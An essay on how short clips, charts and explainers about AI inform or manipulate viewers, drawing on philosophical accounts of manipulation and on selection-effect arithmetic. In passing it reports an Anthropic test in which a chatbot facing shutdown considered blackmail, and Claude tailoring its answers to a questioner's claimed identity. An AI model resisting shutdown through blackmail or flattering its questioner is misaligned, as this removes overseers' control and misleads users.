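# Short Public Content About AI Advances: When It Informs and When It Manipulates

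## What short AI content is, who makes it, and what the dispute is about

Short content about artificial intelligence (AI) is any clip, demonstration, chart or explainer that takes seconds to a few minutes to watch or read. AI companies publish it to promote their products, advocacy groups to warn about where the technology may lead, and many independent creators because AI draws views. Few people read technical reports on AI models, so much of what the public believes about AI progress probably comes from short content. The people who make it disagree about whether to show only what a system did or to shape the message to influence the audience, and critics ask when that shaping becomes manipulation.

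An AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a crumbling rooftop drew opposite reactions within days of appearing on X in February 2026. Ruairi Robinson, an Irish film-maker, made the fifteen-second video with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In his post, he described his typed instructions as a "2 line prompt". Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, reposted the clip with the comment "It's likely over for us", which made it go viral, according to The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*. Reese later said in The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) that he could see the technology eliminating jobs all over the industry.

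Some people thought the public needed to see the clip. Robinson called it a dumb joke, but he also complained, in The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), that a lot of people had been ignoring what was coming. The fifteen-second clip reached screenwriters and studio executives who would never have studied a table of benchmark scores.

Others thought that somebody was trying to manipulate them. Aron Peterson, a software developer with a background in film post-production, said he had found green-screen footage on Seedance's own website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. He asked whether Robinson had given the tool that footage and pictures of the actors' faces along with his two-line prompt. The television writer David Slack went further and called the clip a con, Kotaku (2026) reported. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral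 Cruise vs. Pitt video* sided with Peterson but could not find the stunt footage on the site, where many of the links were broken. Peterson's question was still fair, because Seedance accepts reference videos and images as well as text, as Fernandes (2026) explained in *Brad Pitt & Tom Cruise AI Fight Video Goes Viral*.

### Four kinds of short content

Robinson's clip is a capability demonstration, a live or recorded display of an AI system doing something. How much anyone can learn from a demonstration depends on what the system was given, how many failed attempts the maker threw away, and how much editing came afterwards, none of which is visible in the fifteen-second clip.

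A trend chart condenses many test results into a line readable at a glance. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's release date against its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, draws on that chart for its forecast.

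Another kind of short content retells what researchers did and found in an experiment. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid it. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got ten million views. He told this story to fellow creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

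The last kind is the warning or promotional message, which is meant to make people worry, act or buy. ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, has worked with YouTubers on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The AI company Higgsfield promoted itself by sponsoring a cooking contest on the chef Nick DiGiovanni's channel. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication about online video, placed the contest video first in a ranking of sponsored videos, with 17.8 million views.

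The categories sometimes overlap. Spartz's video reported an experiment, while its title served as a warning. Many of these videos also last far longer than a few minutes, but their titles and thumbnails (the still images that represent them in a feed) count as short content because people who scroll past without clicking see nothing else.

### From elite institutions to creators

Most of the warnings come from a movement concerned with existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. For about a decade, the movement largely ignored the general public. Its donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to make elite institutions take the risk seriously. The money brought a steady flow of people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the US government. Public opinion didn't follow. The Seismic Foundation, a group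 of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that finding and cautions that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole human species is in imminent danger.

In 2025 and 2026, several of these groups turned to people who already knew how to hold an audience. ControlAI's view counts show why. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across the two years. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

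The Frame Fellowship trains creators. Its first cohort spent eight weeks in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2026. The organisers picked eleven fellows from more than 150 applicants, including former climate activists and a creator who had recently moved from reviewing books on TikTok. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation or catastrophe. The organisers count more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated seven million views, an average of about 27,000 per piece.

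Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, took a looser approach. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month on the condition that they each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on existential risk from AI, paid part of the cost. The videos could be about anything as long as they weren't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and the organisers repeatedly told fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. They wanted creators with loyal audiences of their own, because some might take up the subject out of conviction and the organisers could call on them later.

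Most fellows did not go viral. The bootcamp's most successful video about AI, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use rather than warning about AI. It drew more than six million views, and he later posted a follow-up that added nuance. One of the organisers said he would encourage fellows to argue against taking existential risk seriously if they felt that way, but the reporter who wrote Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The fellows may have found the arguments good, but living for a month as guests of people who share a belief can produce the same result without any instruction, and the organisers worried about that.

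The YouTube channel AI in Context is a more polished operation and has the largest audiences. It was launched in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. Chana and Floyd wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the founders wanted to "inform, entertain, and energize", with short videos on Instagram and TikTok alongside long ones. The founders had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first documentary, which dramatised the *AI 2027* scenario. 80,000 Hours reported that it passed ten million views, and that a second documentary, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", passed three million.

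Luck and testing both played a part. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release, and tests them against one another for about six hours at a time. Someone watches the numbers almost continuously for the first few days. The team also swaps titles. It found that big text works and that graphs are "surprisingly strong". These tests can measure which thumbnail gets people to click and watch, but not which one gives them a better idea of what the video contains.

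The movement's attempts to measure its own success have a similar gap. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, advertised a creator fellowship as an opportunity for "attention arbitrage", at roughly 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch (2025) refined this measure by multiplying viewing time by ratings for audience quality, message fidelity and message alignment, then dividing by cost. (Austin Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship.) A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, accepted the ratings but argued that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Both sides have a point about cost-effectiveness, but a creator could score very well on minutes or action without anyone checking whether viewers' beliefs had become more accurate.

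The industry runs its own training. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz held an eight-week content bootcamp in San Francisco, the New Media Fellowship, shortly before applications to Plz Don't Kill Us opened. Each side suspects the other of manufacturing opinion, and whether audiences should trust creators depends a good deal on who pays them.

### What people already see

These posts appear in feeds that already contain a lot of AI content. In *Memes > Doom*, the political scientist Andy Hall and his collaborators studied what those feeds contain. They gathered about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative sentiment about AI and had more than two billion views in total. After software transcribed the speech, two large language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sorted the videos in successive passes, first by relevance and stance,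 then through a stricter check with confidence scores, and finally into a fixed list of topics. The team set the thresholds by comparing the models' output with hand-checked samples, and weighted each topic by its views.

Videos that embrace AI outnumbered videos that oppose it by about three to one. Hall calls the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" because many of the videos counted as positive use AI without expressing an opinion about it.

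| Adopters | Share of views | Resisters | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Breakthrough science | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

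Scientific breakthroughs, the laboratories' favourite story, and existential risk, the safety movement's, both get little attention here. Hall gives the three-to-one ratio for numbers of videos. If it also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of views in the sample and scientific breakthroughs for less than 1%. Someone who sees a careful clip about AI capabilities has most likely just scrolled past entertainment and job-application tips.

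The ratio deserves some caution. A search for sentiment keywords misses videos that show AI without using such words, and a transcript captures little of a meme that has music and no speech. Hall publishes no error rates for the models' sorting. One reader pointed out that the study codes only the creator's stance, so a video with two million views and a comment section full of contempt counts as adoption. Another objected to treating memes made with AI as a favourable view of AI. That objection has some force, because without the memes the ratio falls from three to one to about 1.7 to one, again assuming that it holds for views. The sample is also small. YouTube (2026) reports that Shorts, its short vertical videos, average 200 billion views a day, so the views on everything Hall collected equal about 1% of one day's Shorts views. The analysis is good evidence that everyday uses crowd out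 the elite debate, but much weaker evidence about what viewers think.

### Show it plainly, shape it, or say little

One response to such a feed is to show what a system did and under what conditions, and let the audience draw the conclusion. AI may change people's work and politics, so they have a claim to see the evidence and weigh it for themselves. There are also practical reasons to avoid exaggeration, since an impressive capability doesn't need it and a viewer who catches it once may discount the honest clips that follow. If Robinson had posted every file he gave Seedance along with his two lines, he would have answered Peterson's question on the first day.

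Strategic framing means choosing emphasis, wording, emotion or messenger for its expected effect on the audience. Its defenders can argue that every presentation involves choices, and that a fifteen-second video has to leave out nearly everything. A careful video informs nobody if nobody opens it, as Spartz found with "blackmail" and ControlAI found with its own channel. Companies with products to sell frame their material freely. If the danger is real and advocates don't compete for attention, the public will watch things like the pandas instead. Spartz has since moved towards narrative videos about AI takeover because, he says, stories reach "the most primal caveman emotion".

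Communicators don't always fit one position. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, advises creators to avoid the field's jargon, and he tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks we might all die. This is plain speech and, by his account, his sincere view, but he states the conclusion before giving the evidence. Hank Green accepted sponsorship from ControlAI, though he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and he says he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions.

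A third option is to say little to the general public, which is roughly what the safety movement did during the years it spent trying to win over institutions. A vivid warning about a capability also advertises it. The alarm over Robinson's clip, for example, gave ByteDance valuable publicity. Frightening talk may have worse effects. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, though Lehane has an obvious interest in that explanation. Saying little also has a drawback, because other people keep posting about AI when careful people stop.

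Two of the year's best-known clips suggest that accuracy can't decide between these positions. In one, released in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Anthropic's chatbot Claude about privacy, and Claude produced alarming answers about corporate surveillance. More than two million people watched. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) criticized the video because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, not because Sanders had faked anything. Gizmodo (2026) reported that when users repeated the exercise, Claude's answers conceded massive data collection if the questioner claimed to be Sanders and played it down if he claimed to be Donald Trump. A viewer could therefore watch a real exchange and come away falsely believing that a machine had disclosed its maker's secrets.

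Robinson's clip may have worked the other way round. If Peterson was right and the two-line story left out most of the input, a viewer who concluded that AI video had improved a great deal would still have been correct. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places Seedance 2.0 at or near the top of the rankings by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. But the viewer would have underestimated the work such a scene takes, and the apparent ease was what frightened screenwriters.

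Spartz's title is harder to judge than either. The detail behind "murder" came from Anthropic's own paper, so he could defend the word as accurate. But he chose it because the milder word had failed to attract a large audience, and ten million people learned about the experiment through it. If a frightening word pushes a viewer into believing something true, nobody has lied to her, but whether anybody has wronged her depends on what manipulation is.

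## What separates manipulation from information

Manipulation falls somewhere between honest argument and force. Philosophers call it rational persuasion when someone gives people reasons and lets them weigh those reasons for themselves. Deception is an attempt to make people believe something the speaker thinks is false, and coercion leaves them no acceptable choice. People commonly call guilt trips, flattery, nagging and scare tactics manipulation, though none of these requires a lie or a threat.

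Many kinds of influence are neither argument nor force, and *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* points out that not all of them are manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. An employer learns almost nothing from a good suit about how the applicant looks on an ordinary day, so the suit isn't much of a reason to hire him, but it would be odd to call him a manipulator.

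Most disputes about short AI content are over this middle ground, where everything in a clip is true but some viewers still feel manipulated. Faked demonstrations are easier to judge, because no one needs a theory of manipulation to condemn them.

### Four definitions

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, defined manipulation as influence on people's choices that doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. He borrows a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and calculating. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to keep System 2 from engaging. People who learn how they were manipulated tend to feel used with good reason.

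Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would count a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice as a manipulator. The word makes manipulation a matter of degree, so somebody has to judge how much thought a decision deserves. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a clip and still disagree about whether it manipulates. Sunstein thinks this vagueness is proper.

A second group of philosophers thinks manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains why people object so strongly to subliminal advertising, since they can't argue with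 a message they don't know they have received.

The standard objection is that people often manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Some philosophers have replied that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods, but the teenager's intention is also obvious.

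Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. On this view, deception is the kind of manipulation that works on beliefs.

This definition has trouble with nagging too, because worn-down parents may have accurate beliefs about the phone. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to fix this by counting a choice against one's own better judgement as another kind of mistake that manipulators induce. Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. Some say manipulators try to give people beliefs or feelings that the manipulators themselves regard as faulty, while others say the beliefs or feelings have to be faulty in fact. The difference matters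 a great deal when the person making the clip is sincere.

Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argued in *(Online) Manipulation* that hiddenness can't define manipulation, since manipulation is sometimes overt. He called it careless influence, meaning that manipulators pick whatever method works and disregard whether it shows people a reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explained that he now calls this attitude indifference because "carelessness" made manipulators sound lazy, when many of them scheme with great care.

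Klenk's definition suits the internet, where people often choose words and pictures by testing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever holds people's attention. Such an algorithm could easily end up using tricks that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them, even though software has no intentions. One solution is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The same reasoning would apply to the people who test thumbnails for 80,000 Hours, though a viewer can rarely see how much care they took.

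### One clip, four verdicts

Suppose a creator posts a thirty-second clip of an AI system preparing a small company's annual accounts from a folder of receipts. Every frame is real and the accounts are correct. Tense music plays throughout, and the caption reads "your job is next". She chose the music and caption because similar ones had brought her more views, and she has never checked whether the caption is true. A company that sells retraining courses paid her, and viewers have no way of knowing this.

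Of the philosophers, Sunstein comes closest to discussing this clip. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that combines accurate quotations from an opponent with ugly photographs and frightening music. He thinks it plausible to call this manipulation to the extent that it gives voters too little to deliberate with. The accounting clip is better than that advertisement because viewers learn something from the footage. But they don't learn how often the system fails, what it costs or who checks its work, and the music affects them before they can ask.

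For Susser and her or his colleagues' definition, what matters is what viewers could easily notice.

A viewer can hear the music, and although she may not notice how it affects her sense of danger, she could work it out if she stopped to think. But she couldn't tell from the clip that a course provider had paid for it. On this definition, the hidden payment and the use of people's worry about their livelihoods are together the strongest reason to call the clip manipulative.

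Under Noggle's definition, the creator leads nobody astray by her own standards, because she isn't trying to make anyone believe something false and doesn't care what they believe as long as they watch. If we judge by the facts instead, the answer depends on the viewer. The same caption reaches an accountant whose employer is about to buy the system, who has reason to worry, and a bricklayer, who has been frightened for nothing. Klenk's definition fits this creator well, because she wanted views and didn't consider whether the music and caption gave anyone a reason to worry.

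Changing one feature at a time shows what each definition is sensitive to.

| Version of the clip | Too little reflection (Sunstein's test) | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs or feelings | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes, to a degree | Yes, through the hidden sponsor | Not by the maker's standards; for many viewers, by the facts | Yes |
| Sincere maker | No change | No change | Not by her standards; by the facts, if she is wrong | Depends on how she chose the music and caption |
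| Visible sponsor | Slightly less | Probably not | No change | No change |
| No music | Less | No change | Less pressure on feelings, same belief | Depends on why she left it out |
| False caption | Yes, strongly | Yes | Yes | Yes, though "deception" fits better |

Suppose a creator honestly believes that AI will soon take most office jobs. On the version of Noggle's definition that uses her own standards, she isn't manipulating viewers, because she wants them to believe what she believes and fear what she fears. On the factual version, she is manipulating them if she is wrong. Klenk's definition depends instead on whether she is indifferent to reasons. A sincere person can be as indifferent to them as someone chasing views if she decides that the cause is too important to worry about how she wins people over.

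The creator's sincerity doesn't affect whether Sunstein would call the clip manipulative, because it doesn't help viewers think. It could affect how much he objects, since he is more lenient towards manipulators who are both benign and informed. But he puts uninformed manipulators in the same category as malign ones, so a creator who means well but hasn't checked gets no leniency. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a similar view, that someone can manipulate through recklessness about her methods without being aware of any intention to do so.

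**A visible sponsor.** If the words "paid for by a company that sells retraining courses" stay on the screen throughout, the main thing that was hidden is now disclosed. Sunstein would probably be a little more lenient too, because people know what advertisements are for and expect them to play on moods. But he regards openness as necessary, not sufficient. A cinema that announced subliminal advertising before the film would still be doing something wrong. Klenk's verdict stays the same, because the creator chose the music and caption for the same reasons as before. Whether viewers notice such labels is a separate question.

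Removing the music gives viewers more room to think and puts less pressure on their emotions, although the bricklayer still reads in the caption that he is next. For Klenk, it depends on why the creator left the music out. If she did it because silent clips were getting more views that month, she is as indifferent as before. Two identical clips could therefore get different verdicts, which will seem absurd to anyone who thinks manipulation has to be visible in the content, but less so if the question is whether to trust the creator's next clip.

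**A false caption.** Now the caption reads "this company has already fired its accountants", and the creator knows that it hasn't. Under all the definitions, she has a reason not to post it, though we can explain what is wrong with an outright lie without calling it manipulation. Klenk separates deception, in which the speaker wants people to believe something false, from manipulation, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they believe is true. If she had passed on a rumour about the accountants without caring whether it was true, she would be closer to manipulation in Klenk's sense.

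Drew Spartz's "murder" title falls between these versions, since he picked the word to attract attention but had some basis for it in Anthropic's paper. Under Klenk's definition, the answer depends on whether he would have used the word without that basis. Under Noggle's, it depends on whether he thought "murder" gave people a fair idea of the experiment. The title's effect was not hidden, and people who clicked got a video to think about, but many more scrolled past and got only that one word.

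### When a maker admits to manipulating

A creator could accept that her clip manipulates people and still say she was right to post it. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified. Most philosophers don't think it is always wrong. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb.

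Advocates who believe that AI could kill everyone may feel they are in the interrogator's position. But on a common view, manipulation counts against an action even when the results outweigh it, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Advocates would have to show both that the danger is real and that an honest clip would have failed. Their audience has also done nothing to lose its claim to honest treatment.

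Sunstein also makes a practical objection, which he traces to John Stuart Mill, that people usually know more about their own circumstances than anyone trying to steer them. The creator of the accounting clip doesn't know whether a particular viewer is two years from retirement, has savings, or is about to spend them on a course he doesn't need. He could fit facts to his own life if she gave him any, but if she simply frightens him, she makes part of the decision for him without knowing what it involves.

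He does allow exceptions. If graphic warnings on cigarette packets save many lives and plain facts wouldn't, he thinks there is a good case for them. That argument depends on evidence of what the warnings achieve, so an AI advocate who borrows it needs evidence of what their content achieves, not just how many people viewed it.

### True information can manipulate

A clip with nothing false in it can still manipulate people. Sunstein gives the example of officials who warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. The warning is true, but the risk would go from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and people who heard those numbers might not be much concerned. If the officials chose "triple" because it was more alarming, Sunstein thinks it reasonable to say that they manipulated people, at least mildly. A chart is manipulative in the same way if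 it presents an AI model's score as having tripled but leaves out that the score went from 1% to 3%.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case with higher stakes. A ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile and has already decided not to provide. He doesn't want to upset her by saying so, so he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, but he chose the one that would make her give up something she wanted.

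An unavoidable kind of influence can still be wrong when someone uses it on purpose against another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The example is a reply to defenders of strategic framing who argue that the doctor had to present the number one way or the other.

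The story doesn't show that deliberate framing is always manipulative. The doctor could have given both numbers, but a creator with room for only one sentence can pick the one that would help viewers most. Sunstein doubts that it is manipulation to tell people how much money they lose by wasting energy rather than how much they would gain by saving it, because they can still assess the overall effect. Choosing which true results to show raises a further problem, which can be studied mathematically.

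Gorin goes further and argues that people can manipulate with good reasons and sound arguments. He rejects the view, which he considers dominant among philosophers, that manipulators always bypass or subvert a person's reasoning. The philosopher Claudia Mills had observed that manipulators care whether a reason works rather than whether it is a good one, and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good. Gorin points out that this doesn't follow, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best.

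Gorin gives the example of a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he tries to win her trust by giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin says that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along, even though everything he told her was true and he had fully engaged her reason.

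Some will object that the friend came away with good advice and true beliefs, so the man's plan was wicked but the advice was just advice. Gorin's other example is harder to dismiss. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that she can't win on it. She adopts popular policies on everything else, argues for them well, and wins. Once in office, she pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. They had good reasons to vote for her platform, and she used those reasons to get something they didn't want.

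An AI company that publishes accurate demonstrations only because accuracy happens to sell its product would be in a similar position, and so would a channel that posts careful explainers to build trust it intends to use for something else. Viewers lose nothing as long as accuracy benefits the people making the clips. When it no longer does, those people may mislead an audience that has learned to trust them, because they were never committed to accuracy. Even careful fact-checking of a single clip won't reveal that lack of commitment.

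### Emotion that fits the facts

An emotional appeal can help people better understand something they already know, even if it teaches them no new facts, so not every emotional appeal is manipulation. For example, a parent might ask a child to imagine being the target of a cruel joke, or a driver might watch a graphic film about texting at the wheel.

A more useful test is whether the emotion fits. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so fear fits when there is a danger and the fear is roughly as strong as the danger warrants. People can be too frightened, or frightened of the wrong thing, but they can also be too calm, in which case a frightening clip may bring their feelings closer to the facts. Noggle's definition allows for this, because it counts an attempt to produce an emotion as manipulative only if the emotion doesn't suit the situation.

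Fear that doesn't fit the situation can distort decisions people make later. In another of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that will tighten their hold on power. They alarm the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety and too little to the law's other effects. An advocacy clip followed by a petition, or a promotional clip followed by an offer of a course, can work the same way if it causes more fear than the danger warrants.

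Music makes it hard to match viewers' fear to the evidence, because the same tense track would frighten them equally whether the AI system did the accounts perfectly or got them wrong. If the added fear happens to suit the accountant, the same clip will be too frightening for the bricklayer. A caption listing which tasks the system completed and how often it failed would let each of them work out how worried to be.

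The same test applies to reassurance. Suppose the AI company posts the same thirty-second clip with cheerful music and the caption "your job just got easier". For an accountant whose employer plans to cut half the department, calm fits the facts as poorly as the bricklayer's fear did. People tend to notice frightening music more readily than cheerful music, perhaps because they have heard so much cheerful music in advertisements.

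Sunstein suggests settling such questions with evidence where possible. If people understand the risks of smoking better after seeing a graphic warning, there is a good argument that the warning doesn't manipulate them. He also considers the argument that governments may use emotional warnings because cigarette advertisers had been working on smokers' emotions for years. AI safety advocates could say the same about technology companies. The weakness of the comparison is that doctors know roughly how dangerous cigarettes are, whereas experts disagree enormously about the danger from AI. Experiments can measure how fear affects an audience, but not how much fear AI warrants. A maker can therefore honestly believe that great fear fits the facts while a well-informed viewer honestly disagrees, but she can still give him enough to judge for himself.

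This disagreement also makes it easy to use the word "manipulation" too loosely. The encyclopedia quotes a critic who thought two economists were too quick to suspect manipulation whenever poorer people made choices the economists wouldn't have made. Someone who comes away from a clip about AI terrified or unimpressed may have weighed it well, so his conclusion alone is no evidence that anyone manipulated him.

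### Questions to ask of any clip

In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of his book on manipulation, Shlomo Cohen suspects that no definition will ever capture all of it. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, thinks that for many practical purposes this doesn't matter much. It is more useful to find the particular feature that made someone complain and ask whether that feature is a problem. A viewer can put the following questions to a clip, and a maker can answer them before posting it:

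- What is the viewer supposed to believe afterwards, and is it true of the person watching?
- What did the maker know about the system's failures, costs or human help that would change a reasonable viewer's mind?
- Would the music, wording and editing have been the same if the result had been much weaker?
- How worried or excited would someone be who had seen the whole test?
- Who paid for the clip or gains from it, and could a viewer easily find out?
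- If the maker explained why she chose each element, would her audience feel used?
- Would she change a successful clip if she learned that it was leaving people with a false belief?

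## Choosing which results to show

When a maker picks one clip from many attempts and doesn't show viewers the rest, the clip is selected evidence, meaning true evidence chosen by someone who also saw evidence she left out. A simple calculation shows how much the discarded attempts matter.

Suppose an AI system that books travel is either reliable, succeeding 90% of the time, or unreliable, succeeding 20% of the time. A viewer who has no idea which it is starts at even odds, then watches the system book a trip correctly. If the maker ran one attempt and would have posted it whatever happened, that success is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as probable from a reliable system as from an unreliable one. Multiplying even odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so the viewer should now be about 82% confident that the system is reliable.

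Now suppose the maker ran ten attempts and posted a success if she had one. A reliable system will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. But an unreliable system fails all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so she gets a usable clip the other 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.12, and the viewer should be only about 53% confident that the system is reliable, even though the footage could be identical.

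| Attempts the maker could pick from | Chance that an unreliable system yields a success | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the system is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

Most viewers don't know how many attempts the maker made. Someone who thinks one attempt and ten attempts are equally likely should be about 63% confident that the system is reliable. Someone who never considers the question will probably treat the clip as a random attempt and be 82% confident. They will be that confident about nearly nine in ten of the unreliable systems whose makers tried ten times.

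A hand-picked clip can still be good evidence for a more modest claim. Suppose the clip came either from the reliable system or from one that succeeds only 1% of the time. The weaker system would succeed at least once in ten attempts less than 10% of the time, so the clip is about ten times as probable from the reliable system. A viewer who first thought the two equally likely can now be 91% confident that the clip came from the reliable one. If a system can't do the task at all, picking can't produce an honest clip of it succeeding. So a maker who shows her best attempt can fairly claim that the system has done the task, but not that it usually does.

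### Why the rule for choosing matters

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If he has enough true facts to choose from, and you adjust your belief for each one he tells you, he can make you believe whatever he likes.

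Yudkowsky's simpler example uses a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says that how confident you should be that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided which flips to report.

The arithmetic supports his claim. The speaker says the same sentence in each of the following cases, but how confident you should be depends on how he chose which flips to report. If he settled on those three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds, and you should be 89% confident. If he reports every head he sees, the other seven flips were tails, and you should be about 6% confident. If he reports any three heads whenever he has at least three, you should be about 59% confident.

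The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. Whether she should switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If he always opens an empty room, switching doubles her chance of winning, but if he opens one only when she has already picked the money, switching guarantees that she loses.

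Viewers who take this lesson too far can use it to dismiss any clip they dislike, because someone chose every clip. Yudkowsky warns against this. He points out that people annoyed by an opposing argument usually know their own side's best points already. They have no reason to imagine that there are more, and the blue stamp is still evidence. Viewers need to be most careful when they are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only, as many people watching a clip about AI are.

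A weak clip can also backfire when viewers expect to see only the best results. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models each argument as a data point from a normal distribution. If people assume that a speaker is showing them his best points, one mediocre point in his favour can reasonably move them against him. A launch video that shows a system slowly booking a single one-way flight might therefore leave viewers less impressed than no video at all, even though the system succeeded.

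### When silence gives a seller away

Sceptical viewers should be able to protect themselves by treating silence as a bad sign. Milgrom (1981) formalised this idea in *Good News and Bad News*, using a salesman who earns a larger commission the more a buyer purchases. The salesman can withhold any of his data about the product but can't falsify it, because the buyer can check it or because the law forbids it. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

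Suppose three companies have each tested a travel-booking system, with success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, and everyone knows that they have the results. The company with 90% publishes. Customers then assume that a silent company did worse, so the company with 50% also publishes to avoid being confused with the one at 20%. Everyone now knows the last company's score, even if it stays silent.

Milgrom's own proof is different. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average. Since his opinion is never too low, it can't ever be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding data.

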